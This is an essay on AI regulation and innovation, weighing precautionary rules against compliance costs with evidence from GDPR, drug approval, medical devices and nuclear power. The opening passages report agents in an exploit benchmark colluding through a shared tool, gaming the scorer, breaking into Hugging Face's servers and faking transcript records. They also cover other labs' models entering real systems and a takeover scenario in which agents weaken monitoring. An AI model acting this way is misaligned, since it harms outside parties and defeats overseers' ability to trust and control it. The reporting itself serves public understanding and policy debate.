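A different kind of evidence has since come from a test OpenAI ran in July 2026 of how well its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives each agent a target program and tells it to use one particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Two staff members from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research.

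OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks in ExploitGym are impossible to solve in the required way, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that they could leave messages in a shared tool for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. They did not submit them, because they believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of 11 July they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

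Of 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90% joined the attack, although they recognized in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. METR also described one agent that refused because the action was "malicious", and readers singled out this case when *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* appeared on the forum LessWrong. Some agents ran experiments for the group even though this meant giving up their own chance of passing. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, which showed an agent running one command when it had run another.

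Developers other than OpenAI have had such cases too. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, and it found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

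Theories of AI takeover assume that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend, cooperate to get around restrictions and hide what they have done. In the Hugging Face case, agents did each of these things to some degree, which is a good reason to take the theories more seriously.

But the agents were trying to pass a test, and where METR saw them reason about altering transcripts, they always aimed to fool the scorer rather than people. Much of the activity stopped when their runs ended. OpenAI had also switched off safety filters that would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the transcripts, though about 5% of the agents involved ran on that model.

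Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then bring in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and, as governments came to depend on AI, gain control of much more. Some readers asked how agents would get from there to real power. Another suggested that "rogue agency" was the wrong description for a system trying very hard to complete its task.

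A simple calculation shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose a takeover requires four steps: agents break rules to reach their goals, they cooperate and conceal it, they keep a hidden operation going, and they turn it into control over a society. If each step had a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the total would be about 6%. If the incident made the first two steps certain, the total would rise to 25%. That is a large increase, but the 25% depends entirely on guesses about the last two steps, which no incident has yet tested.

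The case for rules on testing and incident reports does not depend on those guesses, because AI agents have already broken into other people's computers. A legislator who thinks extinction is science fiction can still want developers to isolate their tests properly.

### Comparisons with earlier panics

Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some changes, are enough. He thinks that industry self-regulation and a comprehensive AI law both wrongly treat AI as a single technology, when it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence. This argument is about which rules work, and it could be right even if the danger is serious. Covid killed millions of people, so comparing AI to it is a poor way to show that the fear is baseless. The comparison could at most show that governments can respond badly to a real threat.

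The alarm over online pornography in the 1990s is a better example of fear exceeding the evidence. In 1995 Time magazine put "cyberporn" on its cover, relying on a study that other researchers quickly discredited. Congress passed the Communications Decency Act the next year, and in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down its main limits on indecent material online. Adam Thierer, the advocate of permissionless innovation, calls such episodes "technopanics" and thinks they follow a pattern.

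However, a list of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false without a count of the warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos. It is also unclear which past cases resemble AI. Many of the people who warn about AI work on it, which was rarely true of those who warned about online pornography. Some critics suspect people at AI companies of raising alarms for profit.

### How much evidence to wait for

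Frazier wants regulators to intervene "only for proven, empirical risks at the frontier" and to leave most AI alone. He presents this as applying ideas from Amodei, whose January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* warned against "doomerism" and against demands for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Frazier adds that Amodei's financial stake in AI calls for some scepticism. The advantage of Frazier's standard is that legislators would write fewer rules for problems that never arrive or that differ from what they imagined.

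But Amodei also argued that companies have no clear business reason to disclose some of what they know about training their models, even though regulators probably need that information. If he is right, waiting for proof gives the companies much control over when it appears.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made this their central argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. They argued that the first aim of AI policy should be to produce the evidence, for example by requiring developers to document their models and report incidents.

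The Hugging Face investigation supports them. OpenAI invited the investigators, agreed the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. METR praised OpenAI's openness and said that no important redaction had gone unexplained. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go beyond the scope of this one and establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

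Frazier's position is closer to this than his phrase about proven risks suggests. He wants AI laws to expire unless legislators renew them, and to fund or require the collection of data on whether they work. A temporary law that made developers report incidents and let investigators in would meet both demands. The remaining disagreement is over stronger measures, such as blocking a model's release, when the evidence is suggestive and the harm might be permanent.

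## The argument that precaution slows AI development

A government that blocks a model on suggestive evidence may be holding back a useful product for nothing. Adam Thierer, the advocate of permissionless innovation, has made the fullest case against taking that chance. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, told a House subcommittee that Europe's approach to technology is "regulate-first" and America's is "try-first", and that American states were importing the European one. In other testimony to the House that year, Thierer complained of "fear-based regulatory policies". The Harvard economist Jason Furman, in *Regulating AI*, makes a more moderate version of the case, and Sacks and many technology investors make a blunter one. Put together, their argument has four premises:

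1. Precautionary rules make AI development more expensive, slower or legally uncertain.
2. Companies therefore develop less that is useful.
3. The lost benefits exceed the harm that the rules prevent.
4. Narrower rules made later, or liability, would do better.

Someone can accept the first two premises and still support a rule, if the harm it prevents is large enough.

### What a rule can slow

"AI development" covers several activities, and a rule may slow one without affecting the others.

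| What changes | A rule that could cause it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability grows more slowly | A cap on the computing power used in training | Sales of existing models |
| Deployment comes later | A licence before release | Training of the next model |
| Start-ups struggle | A costly audit for every company whose software helps decide whom to hire | Work at large developers, which can afford the audit |
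| Research changes direction | A duty to test models for dangerous abilities | The total amount of research |

In June 2026, a Commerce Department order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed on sale, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. The order mainly affected deployment because it restricted access rather than training. But it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it could have slowed some research inside the company.

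### Fixed costs

Some costs of complying with a rule, such as paying a lawyer to interpret it, are about the same for companies of any size. If compliance costs $2 million a year, it takes up 20% of the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.02% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $10 billion. The start-up might have to lay off several engineers to cover the cost.

Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged this in 2018, according to Reason, when he said that a company like Facebook "inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules and that a smaller one might find it harder. Thierer makes the same point about "Little Tech", citing an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

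If the duty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, as SB 53's main duties do, the start-up in the example pays nothing. A company just above that threshold with a $500 million budget pays 0.4% of its budget. The start-up would not owe SB 53's basic report either, because training a model above the law's computing threshold costs at least tens of millions of dollars.

Even a critic's estimate of the cost of complying with a frontier AI law is small. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read the June version of the RAISE Act and estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply with it. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $300 an hour, the highest figure comes to about $840,000, which is less than 1% of the $100 million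 that a model had to cost before the bill covered it. Asking language models is a rough method, and Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the cost was unpredictable. The law that New York enacted is lighter and doesn't require the outside audits in the June version.

Fixed costs are a better argument against broad laws. California's AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, would have covered almost any computation that a business uses to make important decisions about people. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) used a similar method and estimated that the bill would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. For the start-up with a $10 million budget, that would be 2% to 6% of annual spending.

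Thresholds can also go out of date. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, warned that a fixed threshold might eventually cover routine models and miss smaller ones that became dangerous through more efficient training. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups therefore has to keep revising the threshold or let an agency do it.

### Waiting and legal uncertainty

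Waiting for approval can cost a large developer far more than paperwork does. Suppose a new model would earn $300 million a month and competitors will overtake it in nine months. A three-month wait for a licence removes a third of that time and about $900 million in sales. The start-up loses much less money but may not survive spending $2.5 million over three months with nothing to sell. SB 53 imposes no such wait, and a regulator that did impose one could shorten it by testing the model while the company was still finishing it.

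Uncertainty about the law can stop a project before any rule applies to it. For example, a product might cost $5 million to develop and earn $8 million if the law turns out to allow it, but nothing otherwise. If both outcomes are equally likely, the expected earnings are only $4 million, so a sensible investor would refuse to fund it. This is why Thierer worries about state bills having dozens of different definitions of terms such as "high risk" and "substantial factor".

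But companies also face uncertainty without a rule, as Anthropic found in June. The government's letter arrived on a Friday afternoon and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

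No statute had specified beforehand what level of security Anthropic had to meet, whoever was right about the flaw. The company said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but under a clear process set out in law. Thierer could fairly answer that the order was itself a precautionary restriction. Even so, the episode shows that Congress does not guarantee permissionless innovation by declining to legislate.

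### Differing state laws

If fifty states each require a different report, a company pays the fixed cost up to fifty times. Thierer counted almost 50 AI bills pending in California in September 2025 and over 130 in New York, and noted that the Democratic governors of Colorado, Connecticut and New York had all publicly worried about a patchwork of state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues from the history of other digital technologies that a federal law will help only if it overrides state laws.

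Counts of pending bills exaggerate the problem, because most bills fail. States have also replaced some of their broadest proposals with narrower ones after governors found them too onerous, as Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

State AI laws differ least for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have laws with nearly identical definitions and duties, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The main difference is that Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. A company can write one safety framework for all three states, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. OpenAI has endorsed this convergence, which it calls "reverse federalism".

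Thierer makes a different objection to this outcome, that one or two large states should not set policy for the whole country. The objection is reasonable, but it is about who makes the rules, not the cost of complying with them, which is little more for three matching laws than for one.

Ordinary businesses have more reason to worry. Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce estimates that California's new privacy and cybersecurity requirements cost a small business there nearly $16,000 a year. Most of these businesses will never train a model, so a federal law that covered only frontier developers would not help them.

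### Leaving a market

A company can also avoid a rule by not selling where it applies. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a forthcoming Llama model in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable, although the dispute was mainly over data protection. *Counterpoint*, an opinion piece in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, predicts that engineers and companies will move to whichever countries treat them best.

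Withdrawing from a market makes sense for a company only when complying with the rules costs more than the market is worth. Few AI companies could afford to give up California's customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. They would be more likely to leave a small country that required an expensive licence. Its residents would then lose access to the product, while development elsewhere might hardly slow.

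### Whether useful development falls

Higher costs do not automatically mean less development. Thierer links the two by arguing that engineers learn from failure. They release a product, see what goes wrong, fix it and release a better one. A rule that forbids the release also keeps engineers from learning from it, including about safety. Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) adds that regulators who write rules in advance will miss problems that only experience reveals.

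This is a good argument against making companies prove a product is safe before anyone may use it. It is a weaker argument against requiring them to report incidents, because those reports help other companies and regulators learn from failures.

Furman argues that the EU's more extensive rules have slowed AI progress there, though the study he cites measured venture investment after a data protection law. He gives other reasons for the American lead, such as deeper capital markets and immigration.

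The strongest objection is that a frontier developer will not train a weaker model to save a few million dollars. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, said it would change little at most AI companies and would mainly remove the incentive to "cut corners". If he is right, the law can hardly slow these companies, but it also can't make them much safer, except by stopping them from abandoning the precautions they already take.

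Rules that require testing may move researchers from making models more capable to finding out what is wrong with them. Whether that counts as lost development depends on what the tests find. A hospital might buy a model sooner if somebody has tested it properly.

Furman also points out that zoning laws, environmental rules and local opposition delay data centres and the power stations that supply them, for reasons unrelated to fear of AI. These delays directly limit frontier capability, because training needs computing power. A legislator who wanted faster progress could plausibly achieve more by speeding up permits than by repealing SB 53.

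### The race with China

Sacks warned in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could make it lose that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). On this view, if American companies slow down while Chinese companies do not, the dangerous technology arrives anyway, and China's government has more influence over how people use it. An American rule could then have all the drawbacks of caution without preventing any of the harm.

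This argument is strong against a unilateral halt but weak against a disclosure law, because its force depends on the size of the delay. A rule that slowed American frontier development by 1% would set the country back three to four days a year, and at that rate its lead over China would last for decades. A one-year halt that China did not join would use up the whole lead.

The effect of a licence is harder to judge. While a developer waited for approval, it could go on training the next model and might be able to use the unreleased one itself, so the United States could keep its lead in capability. But businesses and the armed forces would get the model later, and their use of it may matter more to national power than test scores do.

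The comparison also leaves out the limits on how fast Chinese companies can move. Since August 2023, China has required many providers of public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. These rules largely control what the systems produce, but complying with them still takes time.

The United States has used export controls to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightening and loosening the limits several times. American regulators have more room for caution if these controls hold Chinese developers back. Otherwise, the American lead is less secure, whatever Congress decides about safety rules. Anyone who opposes a safety rule to protect that lead should compare the rule's effect on it with the effect of selling China more or fewer chips.

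In September 2026, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if they thought it necessary, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He objected to their requests for an antitrust waiver, "so you can form a cartel", and for a government approval process. This makes his position harder to follow, because a voluntary slowdown at two leading developers could shrink the lead over China as much as a compulsory one. Sacks could reply that their American rivals would carry on and that a company can reverse its own decision faster than Congress can repeal a law.

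### Lost benefits against prevented harm

Like Sunstein, Furman wants regulators to count the harm that delay would do. He also wants them to compare AI with humans, not with "the Almighty". A self-driving car that sometimes crashes still saves lives if it crashes less often than a human driver.

*Counterpoint* attributes up to 15,000 deaths to the Food and Drug Administration's slow approval in the 1980s of misoprostol, a drug for stomach ulcers. It also cites a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, in which a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars causes 15,500 additional deaths and a 25% delay causes 112,400. The exact figures depend on how much safer the cars turn out to be, but the deaths would be real and would get little publicity.

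However, these examples concern products with a fairly clear use. A law about catastrophic risks from frontier models delays a drug or a car only if it delays a model that the company making it needs. The Mercatus figures do not show how long SB 53 would delay anything.

Estimates of the lives lost to delay also leave out the lives a rule might save. Suppose frontier AI will save 100,000 lives a year, and a rule postpones this by a month, so that about 8,300 lives are lost. Suppose the rule also reduces the chance of an accident that would kill a million people. If it reduces that chance by one percentage point, it saves 10,000 lives on average and does more good than harm. If it reduces the chance by only half a point, it saves 5,000 lives on average and does more harm than good. No one can measure the probability of such an accident precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

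The benefits are uncertain as well. Furman cites forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to annual productivity growth. In an economy of about $30 trillion, a single year of that extra growth would add between $30 billion and $300 billion of output.

Furman writes that a cost-benefit test would do better than the precautionary principle "almost by definition". This is true of the principle as he describes it, which would delay AI until someone proved it "absolutely safe", but the EU AI Act does not require such proof for general-purpose models. A precautionary rule can also pass a cost-benefit test if the possible harm is great enough or irreversible, so agreeing to use the test does not settle which AI laws would pass it.

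### Relying on liability and later rules

Governments could instead respond to harm when it appears and otherwise let companies go ahead. Courts already hear claims over defective products and negligence, and agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration already oversee AI in their own fields. The R Street Institute's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress* quotes Thierer's call for a system that "relies on actual evidence of harm". *The Proper Governance Default for AI* cites a Deloitte survey that found 68% of federal regulations had never been updated. A legislature that is unlikely to correct its mistakes has a reason to wait until it knows enough to regulate well.

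Sacks also wants product liability and market pressure to discipline developers. In theory, a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will spend money on safety as long as each dollar saves it more than a dollar in damages.

The reasoning fails when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a start-up has $10 million in assets and a product with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the start-up can pay at most $10 million if the damage occurs, so the expected cost to its owners is only $100,000. A $1 million safety measure that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $5 million, but the owners would not buy it because it would save them only $50,000.

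Frontier developers have far more to lose than small companies, but a pandemic or a long power grid failure could cost more than any of them is worth. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could price a risk for which they have no claims history. Thresholds that spare small companies the paperwork are the usual remedy for fixed compliance costs, but they rely on liability to restrain the companies least able to pay for a large accident.

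Liability also requires someone to sue and prove what caused the harm. Only the state attorney general can enforce the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, as MultiState notes, so a victim has to rely on general law. *Counterpoint* recommends that courts punish faulty algorithms, but also that legislators expand intermediaries' immunity for what other people do with their services. If that immunity covered an AI developer whose model helped a criminal, liability would give the developer little reason to prevent the misuse.

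A government can use both liability and rules. The EU applies its AI Act, and according to Constantin, it will also treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, so a victim will not need to prove negligence.

Some opponents of heavy regulation still accept lighter rules. Thierer told Congress that it could consider federal transparency requirements or "tailored liability rules" while overriding state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed instructions.

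Thierer accepts strict precaution for some technologies. In 2022 he wrote that it is generally right only when the possible harm is, for example, highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. He put autonomous weapons in this category but not the vast majority of AI systems, and he thought legislators should not treat most innovations like "a ticking time bomb". But frontier models are a tiny minority of AI systems, and his opponents dispute whether they belong in this category.

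## What studies of regulation and innovation have measured

Thierer's first two premises are that precautionary rules raise costs and that companies develop less as a result. Economists have tested similar claims about privacy, labour, medical and nuclear rules for decades, but they have had little chance to test them on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has applied only since 1 January 2026.

To measure a rule's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They usually compare changes at companies the rule covers with changes at similar companies it doesn't cover. If European investment falls by 5% after a new European law while American investment rises by 10%, the law's estimated effect is a reduction of about 15 percentage points in investment growth. This method works only if investment in both places would have changed at the same rate without the law.

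### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gave people rights over their personal data and let authorities fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its annual revenue, whichever is larger.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported the most striking effect. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps a quarter had been leaving the store, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. The number available fell by about a third within a year, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so consumers lost successful apps as well as bad ones. Using a model of the app market, the economists estimated that the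 GDPR would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

Janßen and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proper comparison group, because GDPR covers any developer with users in the EU. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figures ranged from 38% to 50%. The researchers took this as a sign that the law had effects worldwide, but the pattern would look the same if something other than the law had removed the apps.

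Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) thought that Google had removed many of the apps that disappeared from its Play Store around the time GDPR took effect. In December 2017 Google announced that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed old apps for the first time in the store's ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before GDPR applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number in its store hardly changed that spring. The researchers also noted that less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue came from Europe, so it would be odd for so many developers to give up the whole world market because of a European law.

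Janßen and colleagues had some evidence that GDPR contributed to the mass exit of apps. Of the apps that asked for sensitive data, 30% left within a quarter, compared with 16% of the others. However, Google's clean-up also targeted apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so this difference doesn't separate the law's effect from Google's. The fall in new apps is better evidence, because it was about as steep in Apple's store, where Google's policies can't explain it. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. GDPR probably did reduce the number of apps, but nobody knows how much of the mass exit it caused.

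The main study of investment, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. After the regulation began to apply in May 2018, European ventures got fewer deals and less money relative to ventures elsewhere. The effect was much smaller between the law's enactment in 2016 and that date.

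The estimated effect changed between versions of the research. The first version found 18% fewer deals and a fall of more than half in the capital invested, according to *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), a summary by ITIF, the think tank that wants policymakers to reject precaution for AI. That version had at most six months of data from after the law took effect. A later press release on PR Newswire reported 26% fewer deals a month and 34% less money per deal. AdExchanger, a trade publication, reported that the published article found a 36% relative drop in investment.

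A drop in European deals relative to American ones can also overstate the worldwide loss. If Europe and America would each have had 100 deals, and ten move from Europe to America, Europe ends up 18% behind although no deal has disappeared. Some investors did move after GDPR. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU and that investors shifted towards ventures closer to home. For a European legislator this is still a loss, because the start-ups that get funded are in America rather than Europe.

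Ventures that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers suffered most. A broad AI law that covered every company whose software handles customers might do similar damage. The result is much weaker evidence about the companies that SB 53 mainly targets. Anthropic, for example, has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's stock market prospectus.

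### French companies with 49 employees

French companies take on extra labour duties, such as setting up a works council, when they hire their fiftieth employee. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used this threshold to study how regulation affects invention. Their data covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021).

A firm with 48 employees has a reason not to invent anything that would make it grow, because growth would bring the extra duties. As the economists expected, the share of firms that patented anything dropped sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. Firms usually patent more when demand for their products rises for reasons outside their control, but the economists found that those just below the threshold responded much less. This evidence is more convincing than the app study's, because a firm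 with 48 employees is otherwise very similar to one with 40.

In the working-paper version, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the duties lowered innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. That figure depends on their model of the economy, so it is less certain than the drop at the threshold.

The duties reduced only incremental inventions, which improve existing technology. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economists explained that a firm willing to pay the cost of crossing the threshold will aim for a major invention, because it gains little by growing to only 51 employees.

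The French results suggest that exempting start-ups from an AI law may not fully spare them, because the exemption saves them money but also gives them a reason to stay small. SB 53's revenue threshold gives them only a weak reason, since a company that sells $490 million a year would gain little by turning away customers to avoid a duty costing perhaps $1 million. The computing threshold is easier to stay under, because a developer can stop training a little short of 10^26 operations. That might hold back companies trying to catch up with the leaders. The leaders passed the threshold long ago, and training a new frontier model is the kind of large, risky project that the French duties did not seem to discourage.

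### Approval before sale

Drug regulation is the classic case of a rule that makes companies wait for permission. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), counted about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year in the eight years after it. He used the earlier years to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He concluded that consumers lost more from the missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10% on prescription drugs.

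Peltzman had no comparison group, so he could not rule out that companies were running out of easy discoveries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were lighter. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened without the American law, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and other causes tripled it.

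Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) is about high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited 34% longer than the next company with a device of the same kind, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first.

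Stern found that the technology's novelty explained little of the extra time regulators took to approve the first device of its kind. Approval became much faster once the Food and Drug Administration had published guidelines on what it wanted to see, so the first company's delay came mostly from the agency's lack of a settled standard.

A licence for frontier AI would create a worse version of the same problem. The leading developer would be first with almost every model, and regulators would still be working out how to test it. A seven-month delay could also hurt an AI developer more than a heart valve maker, because it could use up most of the time before competitors overtake the model. However, Stern's result suggests that a government could avoid much of the delay by publishing its tests in advance.

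*Regulating the Innovators*, by Parker Rogers, compares kinds of medical device that the agency moved into a less regulated class with kinds it did not move. Companies invented more and better devices in the less regulated group, and serious injuries and deaths did not measurably increase. Rogers thinks companies took more care because they were more exposed to lawsuits. This is good evidence for Thierer's view that liability can sometimes replace approval. The result may not hold elsewhere, though, because the agency chose which devices to move, presumably ones it had learned to trust, and a patient hurt by a faulty device can usually identify its maker in court.

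Opponents of AI licensing also point to nuclear power, where American construction costs rose for decades. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the costs of plants over about 50 years. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this increase. On recent projects, workers completed as little as a thirteenth of the work the industry had expected.

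Regulation may still be partly responsible, because safety rules can raise soft costs too. If requirements change halfway through construction, engineers have to redo the drawings while workers wait. But badly run building sites also contributed to the rise in nuclear costs, so fear of radiation does not explain all of it.

### Rules that lead to inventions

The economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict, well-designed environmental rules could make companies more inventive and more competitive. The weak form of his hypothesis is that such rules lead to some extra innovation, and the strong form is that this innovation more than pays for the cost of the rules.

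The weak form has done fairly well in tests. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer (1997) found that American industries that had to spend more on pollution control later spent more on research but did not obtain more patents. Paul Lanoie and colleagues (2011) surveyed about 4,200 manufacturing sites in seven rich countries and found support for the weak form but not the strong one. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson (2012) found that stricter air-quality rules lowered the productivity of polluting American factories by about 2.6%, which also counts against the strong form.

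The most careful test is Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre's 2016 study of the EU's carbon market, which makes large plants pay for their emissions. They matched companies whose plants were big enough to fall under the scheme with similar companies whose plants were not. The scheme raised low-carbon patenting by up to 10% among the companies it covered, without reducing their other patenting.

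An AI law might have a similar effect on research into testing and monitoring models. The carbon market let each company choose how to cut emissions, and SB 53 likewise lets developers write their own safety frameworks. But a model's safety is harder to price than carbon emissions because nobody has a unit for measuring it.

Supporters of AI rules also cite other regulated industries. In August 2026 Sacks complained that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour rules, and that the car industry has survived safety rules. People often make the same argument about aviation. These examples show that industries can survive safety rules, but not whether they would have been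 larger or more inventive without them.

American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, while airliner makers prospered under the same regulator. The light-aircraft manufacturers blamed much of the decline on lawsuits over old aircraft, and Congress limited such suits in 1994. Recessions and fuel prices probably contributed too. If the manufacturers were even partly right, liability can damage an industry as much as rules can.

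### What AI rules have cost so far

Most figures for the cost of AI rules are forecasts. In 2021, a study for the European Commission estimated that bringing a €170,000 "high-risk" AI system into line with the planned AI Act would cost about €6,000 to €7,000, and that checking its compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a sister organisation of ITIF, used the study to claim that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that the Act's heavy duties would cover only a minority of AI systems and that many companies already did some of the required work. None of these figures covers the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The nearest equivalents for an American frontier law are Rinehart's estimates of less than $1 million a year, which came from language models.

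Companies have launched some AI products late in the EU. Google opened its Bard chatbot to EU users in July 2023, two months later than in most of the world. Apple's AI features for the iPhone arrived in the EU in spring 2025, about half a year after their US release. These delays are weak evidence about precautionary AI rules, because Google was dealing with data protection regulators and Apple blamed a competition law. Meta's dispute over Llama was also mainly about data.

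Italy provided something closer to an experiment when its data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for most of April 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the daily output of programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. In their first analysis, of about 8,000 people, the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered as people found ways around the block. In a later analysis, of more than 36,000 people, less experienced programmers produced more and better code for a while without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Such different results from the same researchers about the same ban are a reason to be careful with any single estimate. Programmers also depend on AI far more now than in 2023, so a similar ban would probably disrupt their work more.

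The European Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, mainly because the technical standards on how to comply were not ready. Stern found a similar problem with medical devices, where a duty is most expensive before the regulator has explained it. Critics of the Act could call the proposal an admission that the rules were harmful, but that would overinterpret it. Companies may have spent money preparing for the original date, but nobody has measured how much.

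### The order against Fable 5

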